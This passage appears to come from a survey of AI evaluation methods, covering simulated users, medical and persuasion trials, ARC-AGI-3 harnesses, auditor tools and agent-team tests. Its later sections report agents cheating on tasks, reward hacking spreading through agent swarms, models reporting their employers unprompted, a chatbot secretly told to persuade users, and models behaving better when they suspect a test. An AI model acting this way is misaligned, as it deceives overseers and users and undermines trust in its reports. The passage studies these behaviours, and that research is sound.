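Another reply is to redefine the construct. Wang and colleagues suggest defining emotional intelligence in AI as recognizing, understanding and responding to people's emotions, leaving out awareness of one's own. STAR similarly turns a statement about being upset into advice for someone who is upset.

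Both replies work, but they remove much of the reason for using human constructs. Psychologists have spent decades studying what conscientiousness predicts in people, but their findings don't automatically apply to a model that scores high on it, so testers have to establish again what each score predicts. The name can also mislead readers into expecting a "conscientious" model to be careful in ways that nobody has tested.

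### One person or many?

Psychometrics also assumes that testers can tell one person from another. Wang and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as one individual when the subject is a language model. A hundred answers from one model might be repeated measurements of one individual, or single measurements of a hundred different individuals. It is also unclear whether a model playing different characters, or a model before and after further training, is the same individual.

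The meaning of reliability depends on whether a model is treated as one person or as a population. Suppose a model gives the bold answer to a dilemma in ten runs and the cautious answer in ten others. The model is unreliable if it counts as one person, but if each run counts as a different person, it represents a divided population and the test may be working as intended. Ye and colleagues find both views in the research. Many studies treat a model as a population of responses and check whether the items of a test agree across them. Others treat it as a single entity and check whether its answers stay the same after small changes, such as reordering the options.

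Wang and colleagues propose using the variance in a model's answers to decide whether to treat it as one person or as a population. Scores vary less when one person retakes a test than when different people take it. They would therefore treat a model as one person if its answers vary as little as one person's, and as a population if its answers vary as much as a group's. They leave open how much variation is enough, but suggest using human data as a guide.

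The evidence so far is mixed on whether a model responds as consistently as a single person. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) treated each of four models as an individual and tested it 100 times. The models' personality scores were less stable than people's and changed more when the questions were reworded. In STAR, by contrast, most models gave nearly the same advice every time, as a single person would.

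A study of word ratings gives the strongest reason to regard each model as an individual. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how positive or how masculine a word seems. The models rated each word five times, for a total of 74.9 million ratings. The researchers divided each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + noise

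The word term is the part of a rating that all the models share. The model term is a model's general tendency, such as rating every word highly. The combined term is how a model's rating of a particular word differs from what the other two terms predict. It accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender. A model's peculiarities on one scale also helped predict its peculiarities on the others, so each model has a stable character of some kind, at least when it rates single words. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether this character affects behavior in other settings.

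Their method also suggests a better way to analyze police personas. Yost and colleagues reported only the average differences between personas, which were small. But a cautious officer and a bold one may differ mainly in dangerous situations, and the combined term would capture this difference.

For most practical purposes, the sensible unit to test is probably the model together with its standing instructions and settings, because that is what companies offer users. Testers can then treat repeated answers as repeated measurements and report how much they vary. A user who asks once gets only one of those answers, so a ten-to-ten split matters to that user whichever unit testers choose.

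### Stated choices and actions

In another of the police scenarios, an officer backs a patrol car into a mailbox. Nobody sees it, and reporting the damage will mean paperwork and perhaps a reprimand. Neither a model nor a person taking the SJT faces these consequences, but an employer can later compare the person's answers with how they behave at work. Yost and colleagues had no comparable record of behavior for their personas.

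STAR is less exposed to this problem because chatbots give advice in ordinary use. If a model tells a user to book the trip to Iceland, that recommendation is the behavior of interest. But the test stops after one reply, before the user can object or mention that their savings account is empty. It also can't show what the same model would do as an agent with access to the user's credit card. That requires a test that lets the model act, for instance in a simulated environment.

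Kocielnik and colleagues found that models' stated intentions can conflict with their behavior. The models stated how strongly they intended to sort words without social bias, and then sorted them. The stronger a model's stated intention in a given run, the more closely its sorting tended to follow stereotypes (a correlation of −0.59, or −0.66 when the statement and the sorting took place in separate conversations). A tester who saw only the stated intentions would have tended to rate the more biased runs as fairer.

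## Conversations with real and simulated users

A situational judgment test stops at the first reply, but a person who asks a chatbot for advice can respond. People mention facts a few at a time and may never mention the one that matters. They misread good answers or object to them. The outcome depends on both the chatbot and the user, who may not follow a correct recommendation.

A tester can score the system's replies or what the person knows, does or believes afterward. The second is closer to what users want, but it partly measures the person. Either way, one conversation is weak evidence, because a different partner would have said different things and received different replies. Testers therefore need many partners, and they often use language models to simulate them.

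### A trial of medical advice with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions worth considering.

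The researchers randomly assigned the 1,298 participants, all adults in the United Kingdom, to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants each read one or two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the medical conditions that led them to choose it. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, and later repeated the experiment using GPT-4o to simulate the patients.

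| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The control group chose the right care about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named one, then about 47% of the control group did. All the groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

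The researchers collected these data in autumn 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026. The trial is still useful because it shows where information was lost between users and chatbots. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, well below the 94.9% they achieved when given the whole scenario, so some of the facts never reached the chatbots. Users then included at most about half of those correct suggestions in their answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were right. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of those were right, so they chose among the suggestions barely better than chance.

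The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and people, because an answer counted as correct if any condition it named was on the doctors' list. A model answering alone could name many conditions, while people usually named one or two. The models alone chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time, so even perfect communication would have left many users with the wrong answer.

Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's opening message left out necessary information, and only seven of those users added more later. Two people asked GPT-4o about the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o sent that person to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. The researchers treat this as inconsistency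 between similar messages. GPT-4o also failed to take a proper history, since a careful doctor would have asked how the headache began before recommending rest.

The models' scores on exam questions did not predict how well their users did. The researchers tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and the models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark. In several of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model answered more than 80% of the matching exam questions correctly, but fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

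Simulated patients came closer to the human averages but were also poor predictors of human results. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did, whereas real people varied. When GPT-4o's simulated patients did 30 points better on one scenario than on another, its human users did only about ten points better. For naming conditions, simulated and human results were unrelated. These estimates are imprecise, with ten scenarios per model, but they don't support replacing people with this kind of simulation.

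Like the actors who tested AMIE, the participants described a written case instead of their own symptoms, so real patients might do better or worse.

### Building a simulated user

A simulated user is a language model that plays the person talking to the AI system under test. Its instructions usually contain a goal, some facts that the tested system doesn't have, a persona and a rule for when to stop. In a test of letter writing, the goal might be to get help writing a complaint to a landlord, and the hidden facts might be the dates of three broken promises. The persona might be a busy tenant who types short messages without capital letters, and the conversation might end when the simulated tenant has a letter worth sending.

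The hidden facts are what make the conversation necessary. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, point out that a system that already had all the user's information could finish the task without talking to anyone. They describe each user message as a random draw that depends on three things:

message at turn t ~ simulator(user's information, message style, conversation up to turn t − 1)

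The user and the tested system know different things, so the system has to ask good questions or make good guesses.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found in *Flipping the Dialogue* that a user simulator with no stated goal is hard to steer toward the task, while one given every detail of the goal mostly repeats its instructions. They settled on a one-line summary of what the user wants, leaving the wording to the simulator.

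Simulated users are usually chatbots told to act like users, but developers have trained chatbots to be thorough, polite and helpful. In one of Naous and colleagues' tests, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked for the answer. A real user who wanted to know would not supply it. The results suggest that a better assistant can be a worse simulated user. GPT-4o stayed in the role of user only 39% of the time and otherwise started answering its own question, while the smaller GPT-4o mini stayed in the role 80% of the time.

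Naous and colleagues therefore trained a model, UserLM-8b, to write the human side of conversations. It learned from 343,951 real ChatGPT conversations to predict what the user would type next, including a marker for the end of the conversation. It stayed in role 94% of the time. It was much better than the prompted chatbots at recognizing when real users had stopped, with an F1 score of 64 compared with 15 or less. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses real endings or predicts false ones.) A detector of AI-written text gave UserLM-8b's messages an average 80% probability of being human-written, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's.

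The choice of simulator had a large effect on the assistant's score. A GPT-4o assistant scored 74.6% on a set of 65 math and programming tasks when GPT-4o simulated the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but no human users attempted the same tasks, so nobody knows which score is closer to the truth. Simulator errors may explain some of the drop. UserLM-8b conveyed about 76% of the information in the original task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and it often invented demands, such as naming a function "rabbit" or avoiding certain built-in commands. An assistant that followed an invented demand could fail a check written for the original task. Real users also leave things out and add odd requirements, but probably not at the same rate.

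### Sounding like a user and behaving like one

A tester can check a simulated user's fidelity by comparing its messages with those of real users, or by checking whether it leads to the same verdict on the system under test as real users do. The second test matters more for an assessment.

Dou and colleagues compared conversations with real and simulated users. They paid 107 crowd workers to work with nine models on math problems or on documents such as emails and blog posts, and collected 909 rated conversations. They then had GPT-4o simulate the same users. With a basic prompt, it was wordy and overly polite. The researchers then gave it a profile of each user, covering traits such as grammar, message length, knowledge of the topic and how the person gave feedback. The rank correlation between ratings from simulated and human conversations rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for math tutoring and from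 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. The simulations cost less than 3% as much as the human study.

These correlations are encouraging, but they probably overstate the simulator's accuracy. The profiles came from the same conversations the simulator was supposed to reproduce. If a poor tutor left a student confused, the profile described a struggling student, and the simulated lesson was more likely to go badly too. Someone testing a new system has no such conversations from which to build profiles. The researchers also calculated the correlations over 27 group averages, one for each combination of a model with a difficulty level or document type. Hard problems may lower all ratings, which would produce some agreement even if the simulator could not distinguish good tutors from bad ones.

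Averaging also hides how much real users differ. When two workers chose the same math problem and got the same tutor, only one of them solved it in 35% of pairs. This helps explain why SimulatorArena and the medical trial seem to disagree. In SimulatorArena, Dou and colleagues mainly compared the average ratings of different assistants. In the medical trial, Bean and colleagues asked how often people would succeed in a particular situation, which is harder to predict, and they used a generic patient prompt instead of individual profiles.

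*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested behavior more directly. It took 150 real sessions with a Chinese AI assistant, cut each off partway and had a simulator continue as the user, so that the continuation could be compared with what the real user had done, including whether the user had given feedback such as a like or dislike.

The researchers tried to improve the simulators with examples. Before each message, a program searched 135,915 real follow-up messages and showed the simulator three that people had written in similar situations. With these examples, 11 of the 12 models tested produced conversations closer in meaning to the real ones. But the examples improved predictions of users' explicit feedback for only three of the ten models with complete feedback results, and average accuracy fell slightly.

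For example, Hunyuan-3, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, matched real users' style best of the 12 models. But when it also had to rate its experience after every turn, on scales such as progress toward its goal, all its ratings stayed the same after the first turn in 82% of sessions. Its messages would have seemed convincing to a tester, even though its reported satisfaction barely responded to the assistant. More specific descriptions of each rating seemed to reduce the problem, though the researchers tried them on other models.

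### Turning fixed tasks into conversations

Simulated users also make scoring harder, because an open conversation has no answer key. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) avoids this problem by starting with a fixed task that has one. It makes that task the user's final request and adds an invented but plausible history that leads up to it.

Suppose the original problem is to find how many pencils Tom has left after buying six boxes of 12 and giving away 20. In the converted version, the user might first ask how many pencils are in five boxes of 12. The user then corrects the number of boxes to six, asks instead how many pencils will be left after Tom gives some away, and finally adds that he gives away 20. The answer is still 6 × 12 − 20 = 52, so the original answer key works and grading doesn't require a judge.

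The example contains all three kinds of change that Tack and colleagues use. A revision replaces an earlier detail, a switch replaces the question, and a reveal adds a missing fact. Each kind occurred twice in the main experiment, which had seven user messages in all.

| Task | Number of tasks | GPT-5.5, original | GPT-5.5, conversation | GPT-5.1, original | GPT-5.1, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
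| School math | 200 | 99.0% | 80.5% | 98.0% | 82.0% |
| Database queries | 100 | 80.0% | 71.0% | 72.0% | 66.0% |
| Web search | 100 | 65.0% | 57.0% | 49.0% | 34.0% |
| Software repair | 50 | 86.0% | 80.0% | 72.0% | 0.0% |

The difficulty of a conversation depends on the task as well as on how the user talks. In math, scores fell most when the user switched questions. GPT-5.5 scored 96% when the user only revealed facts gradually and 97% when the user only revised them, but 87.5% when the user switched questions. In web search, revealing facts gradually lowered scores most, taking GPT-5.5 from 65% to 46%, perhaps because the model started searching before it had enough information.

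GPT-5.1 scored zero in software repair for a different reason. It kept exhausting its limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly by searching through files. Tack and colleagues raised the limit to 200 for two other models that often reached it, and one of them, DeepSeek V3.2, scored 76% in both versions. GPT-5.1's zero therefore reflects its performance under the 100-call limit more than its ability to follow a changing request. GPT-5.5's drop in the same row is three tasks out of 50.

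A further test with database queries suggests that much of the loss comes from failing to keep track of the request. When the researchers restated everything the user currently wanted at each turn, GPT-5.5's score in conversations with switches rose from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for the original tasks. Some of the remaining gap might come from flaws in converting the tasks into conversations, since GPT-5.1 wrote the invented details and earlier questions.

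To keep the answer key, the converted tasks use a scripted user. In the main experiment, the user's messages came from templates and did not depend on the assistant's replies. The assistant must continue from its own earlier replies but never meets a user who misunderstands it, so the tasks are closer to a sequence of fixed items than to a live conversation.

### Therapy without an answer key

Such a conversion isn't possible for a construct like skill in mental health support, because there is no correct final answer to preserve. *MindEval*, by Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) at the health company Sword Health, simulates the patient and has an LLM judge grade the whole conversation.

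Each of the 50 simulated patients has a profile with a personality, symptoms and a four-paragraph life story that leads up to the decision to seek help. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the patients for 20 turns, about as long as a 20-minute text session. The judge gave scores from 1 to 6 for clinical competence, ethical conduct, response to the patient, the therapeutic relationship and typical AI faults such as wordiness.

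All 12 models averaged below 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 3.83, GPT-5 scored 3.60, and the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, scored 2.16. The models did worst on typical AI faults, where even the leader scored 3.11. Scores fell when conversations grew from 20 to 40 turns, which a single-reply test could not have detected. One psychologist complained that a model had offered four options to a severely depressed patient who had so little energy that they could hardly have dealt with them.

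To check how realistic the simulated patients were, the researchers had ten psychologists play some of the same profiles and compared their messages with the simulated ones. The full instructions produced text closer to the psychologists' than simpler prompts did. Without instructions on format, the simulated patients wrote almost ten times as much as the psychologists. This is modest evidence of realism, because the researchers measured closeness on a two-dimensional map that can distort distances, and they compared the simulations with psychologists playing patients rather than with real patients.

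The psychologists also found the simulated patients too cooperative. The patients opened up quickly and accepted suggestions at once, so the test provides little evidence of how a model handles someone who distrusts it or refuses to talk. MindEval also leaves out self-harm and other emergencies, so a good score is no evidence that a model is safe in a crisis. Pombal and colleagues excluded these cases partly because the models either gave uniformly safe answers or refused to take part.

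The lack of an answer key also limits how precise any score can be. When four psychologists compared models that had talked with the same patient, pairs of psychologists agreed on which model was better only 53–76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judge agreed with individual psychologists 56–77% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

Pombal and colleagues report that prompting a leading model worked much better for simulating MindEval patients than training one on human messages. Naous and colleagues found the opposite for simulating ordinary users. The tasks differ enough to explain this, since a simulated user has to sound natural and pursue a brief goal, while a simulated patient has to stay consistent with a long biography.

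### Persuasion as an effect on another person

Testers can measure a speaker's persuasiveness only by its effect on listeners. In the standard method, real people rate their agreement with a statement before and after talking with a persuader, and researchers compare the change with that of people who talked about something neutral. A simulated listener could give the same ratings, but they would be informative only if it responded to arguments as people do, which the fidelity studies give reason to doubt.

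Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. Three experiments measured opinions on British policies on a scale from 0 to 100. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics by vote.

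| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching narrowed the AI's lead, but the debaters' own improvement was not statistically significant.

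Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies worked better. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion very well, better than the number of accurate claims. The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can deliver by text. Debaters and canvassers might do better in person, where typing speed doesn't matter and they can use their voices and faces.

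A fourth experiment measured behavior by letting listeners give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after the conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the change in opinion did not last. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect among the people who returned had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. A repeat of the donation choice after about four and a half months found no remaining effect from the AI or the human persuaders.

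Everyone in these experiments had agreed to discuss the topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use, where the topic might never come up. They built a chatbot service and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other participants used the normal chatbot, and a random subset of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the topic at the end.

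| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, however, the same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, shifted opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in single open conversations.

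Part of the explanation is that the subject seldom came up. Only a third of the covert group had met it after five weeks. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and even so 40% of the group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Velez and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the overall effect by the increase in the share of people whom the chatbot actually argued with, which was 51 percentage points:

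0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is the estimated effect on people who received the argument, and it is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words naming the policy per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but did not shift more.

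The timing of the survey also favored the open conversation, because participants answered immediately after it, while the covert arguments could be weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving an argument was 0.14, about twice the overall figure. This estimate is less reliable because the researchers chose the group after the fact, but it is consistent with the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues observed. A fairer comparison would survey both groups after the same delay.

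The two designs therefore differ much as tests of maximum and typical performance do. The open conversation measures how far a chatbot can move someone who is listening, while the field trial measures the effect of one hidden instruction when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. Even the field trial's estimate depends on the setup. Velez and colleagues paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, which may have given the chatbot more chances to raise the subject than ordinary use would. They also told the chatbot to raise it at most once per conversation. A company that pushed harder could have a larger effect, but its influence would also be easier to detect, because even this restrained version led participants to rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and made them less willing to keep using it.

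## Examiners and environments that adapt to the AI system

An examiner can reply to a chatbot to learn about it, whereas a user replies to get something done. For example, the examiner can give a hint after a wrong answer to see whether the next attempt is better. A game or a simulated workplace can also respond to every move a system makes. Such tests can measure how a system learns and what it does when it gets a chance to misbehave, but each system takes a slightly different test.

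### Test, teach, retest

In what educational psychologists call dynamic assessment, the examiner gives a test, teaches the test taker something about the problems, and then gives a second test of similar difficulty. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, whose work inspired the method, imagined two children who would get the same score on an ordinary test because both solve problems at an eight-year-old's level when they work alone. With an adult's help, one reaches a twelve-year-old's level and the other only a nine-year-old's.

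In some versions, the examiner teaches by giving graded hints and counts how many the child needs. In an invented example with four hints per problem, a child is stuck on a number series. The examiner first suggests looking at the gaps between the numbers, then points out that the gaps grow, then works out the next gap, and finally gives the answer.

| | First test | Hints needed on the six failed problems | Second test, with new problems |
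|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 of 10 | 7 of 24 | 9 of 10 |
| Ben | 4 of 10 | 21 of 24 | 5 of 10 |

Ana gained five of the six points she could still gain, and Ben gained one. Ana also usually needed only the first hint, which is consistent with her larger gain.

Gains are harder to measure than scores because both tests contribute error. If the two tests have the same spread and the same reliability r, and their scores correlate at c, then:

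Reliability of the gain = (r − c) / (1 − c)

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.8 and their scores correlate at 0.6, the gain from one to the other has a reliability of only 0.5, which makes it a poor measure of learning.

An LLM in ordinary use does not change its weights, the internal numbers set during training. It learns only within its context, the text it can currently read, so what it learns in one conversation does not carry over to a new one. An equivalent of dynamic assessment therefore has to put the first test, the hints and the second test in one conversation. The second test needs new problems that follow the same rules, because the model could otherwise copy answers from earlier in the conversation.

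Testers can undo a lesson given to a model by starting a fresh conversation, which they cannot do with a child. Suppose a model solves 40% of the first problems and, after hints, 70% of the new ones. In a fresh conversation without the hints, the same model solves 45% of the new problems. The new problems were therefore slightly easier, and the lesson accounts for only 25 of the 30 points gained. Repeating the whole procedure many times and averaging the results reduces the error in the estimated gain.

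### Games without instructions

In *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of 135 puzzle games, the system has no teacher and must learn from the game itself. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colors. It can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, though not every game offers all of these. Nothing moves until the player acts. The player is told only that this is a game and that the goal is to win.

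The player has to discover what each action does, which rules govern the objects, and what counts as winning. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player sees only colored cells and has to work out which ones are dangerous. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so knowing that green means "go" doesn't help. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player should have learned earlier.

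The score measures how few actions the system needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level and the system needs a, then:

Level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for extra actions. A system that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Here is an invented result for a game with five levels.

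| Level | Weight | Human actions | System's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 16 | 115% (cut from 156%) |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 36 | 69% |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0% |

The weighted average is 51.5%. Finishing four of the five levels limits the game's score to 10/15, or 67%, however efficient the system was.

Only moves in the game count as actions. A system can reason for any length of time between moves, so the score measures how much experience the system needs but not how much computing it uses.

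### What people and models scored

ARC-AGI-3 results usually appear beside a human score of 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this means at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed it. All ten people finished one of the public games, but only two of 14 finished another. Across the 25 public games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and the private games used for official scores are harder. The human baseline for each level comes only from people who finished that level. A system that scores 100% therefore does much better than an average member of the public.

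When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But these scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and determines what information the model keeps from one move to the next.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. With a provider adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves and uses its maker's tools for compressing long conversations. The figures for later models come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, except for Claude's higher score, which comes from ARC Prize's results page. That page doesn't name the harness used, which was presumably the adapter.

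| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even at its lowest reasoning setting, so memory mattered more than extra reasoning. Because the model learns only within its context, a harness that discards its earlier thoughts also discards part of what it has learned. The standard score therefore partly measures how well the model takes notes. ARC Prize uses the standard score to compare companies under identical conditions, but the adapter is probably closer to the human test, since people remember their own reasoning without writing it down. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

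Scores from the two harnesses are not comparable. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol had used the standard harness.

A harness can also contain the knowledge that the test is supposed to measure. Researchers at Duke University built one around three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of a fourth game and stayed at 0% on a fifth. Other systems are better evidence of learning. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tries short series of actions, then records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files it can read later. Its weights were not trained on the test games, and it scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

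The adapter run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished. The leading models have nearly saturated the benchmark, so it now ranks them well only through the standard harness. The games also have fixed rules and a definite way to win, which many real tasks lack.

### Auditor models

A game can't follow up a suspicious answer. Auditor models can. These are language models that plan and run a probing scenario with another model, called the target. Anthropic released a tool of this kind, Petri, in October 2025. One of its studies looked at whether models report wrongdoing by their employer without being asked, and it shows the four steps of an audit:

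1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of the situation and the behavior to look for.
2. The auditor makes up the setting. It writes the target's standing instructions and invents a company, some software tools and a pile of documents, with evidence of wrongdoing buried among them.
3. The auditor gives the target a routine job, such as summarizing the documents for a meeting. It plays the users, makes up the result whenever the target uses a tool, and changes its plan as the target responds. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
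4. A judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception, and researchers read the most worrying ones.

The branching in the third step makes Petri good at finding problems but poor at estimating how common they are. If a target misbehaves in 5% of attempts at a scenario, an auditor that backs up and tries ten times has about a 40% chance of seeing the behavior at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. An auditor that retries more often would therefore make the same model look worse.

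To find out what drove the whistleblowing scores, Anthropic tested seven models while removing one element of the scenario at a time. Removing the instructions that gave the model freedom to act lowered the score most. GPT-5's average, for example, fell from about 0.25 to less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is evidence that the scores respond to the situation and are not just noise. But some models also tried to report companies for putting sugar in candy, so a high score need not reflect concern about harm. Anthropic suspects that these models were following a familiar kind of story.

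Bloom, a companion tool, omits branching so that it can measure how often a behavior occurs (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). One model expands the researcher's description of the behavior, writes many different scenarios and acts them out with the target. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

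To validate Bloom, the researchers instructed Claude models to show ten different quirks, such as forming emotional bonds with users, and hid these instructions from the auditor and the judge. They ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with the same model unaltered. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, where the researchers read the transcripts and found that the unaltered model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. Bloom can therefore detect deliberately added behaviors, but differences between two commercial models may be much smaller.

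Whether a quirk appears can depend on the auditor. One altered model was supposed to become more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. It scored about 6 points higher than the unaltered model with most auditors, but only about 1 point higher when GPT-5 was the auditor.

### Cheating when there is a chance to

Measuring cheating requires an environment in which the system has something to gain and a way to gain it. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

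Twenty-five scenarios are enough to separate the top of this list from the bottom, but not to rank the models at the top. If every scenario had the same number of runs, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. Claude's 4.1% could reflect that pattern or a small risk in every scenario, and a customer would want to know which. A rate above 50% can't come from one or two badly designed scenarios. The two Gemini models also show that knowing which company made a model is a poor guide to how it behaves.

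### Properties of groups

All of these tests examine one system at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in teams. Some constructs exist only in teams, such as an agent's tendency to leave problems for a colleague to deal with.

Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less when others could act instead. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but letting the agents chat as a group or criticize each other's work did not reliably help. Both remedies changed the team's organization without changing the models, which is good evidence that the safety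 score depends on the organization as much as on the model.

Cheating can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

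A simple calculation shows why individual scores can't predict this. Suppose each of six agents has a 1% chance of cheating when it works alone. If they act independently, there is about a 6% chance that at least one of them cheats, and almost always only one will. But if the other five see that cheat succeed and each then has a 94% chance of copying it, all or nearly all of the team will usually cheat whenever one agent does.

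Testing groups of agents is expensive because the unit of measurement is the group. The 256 agents in a network influence one another, so they are closer to one observation than to 256, and testers need many separate networks to know how much the results vary. The test conditions also include the size of the team, the mix of models, and who can see whose work.

### Models that suspect a test

A model, like a person, may behave better than usual when it detects that an examiner is watching. This evaluation awareness is the main threat to the validity of behavioral tests, and an auditor's invented companies and planted evidence can make it worse.

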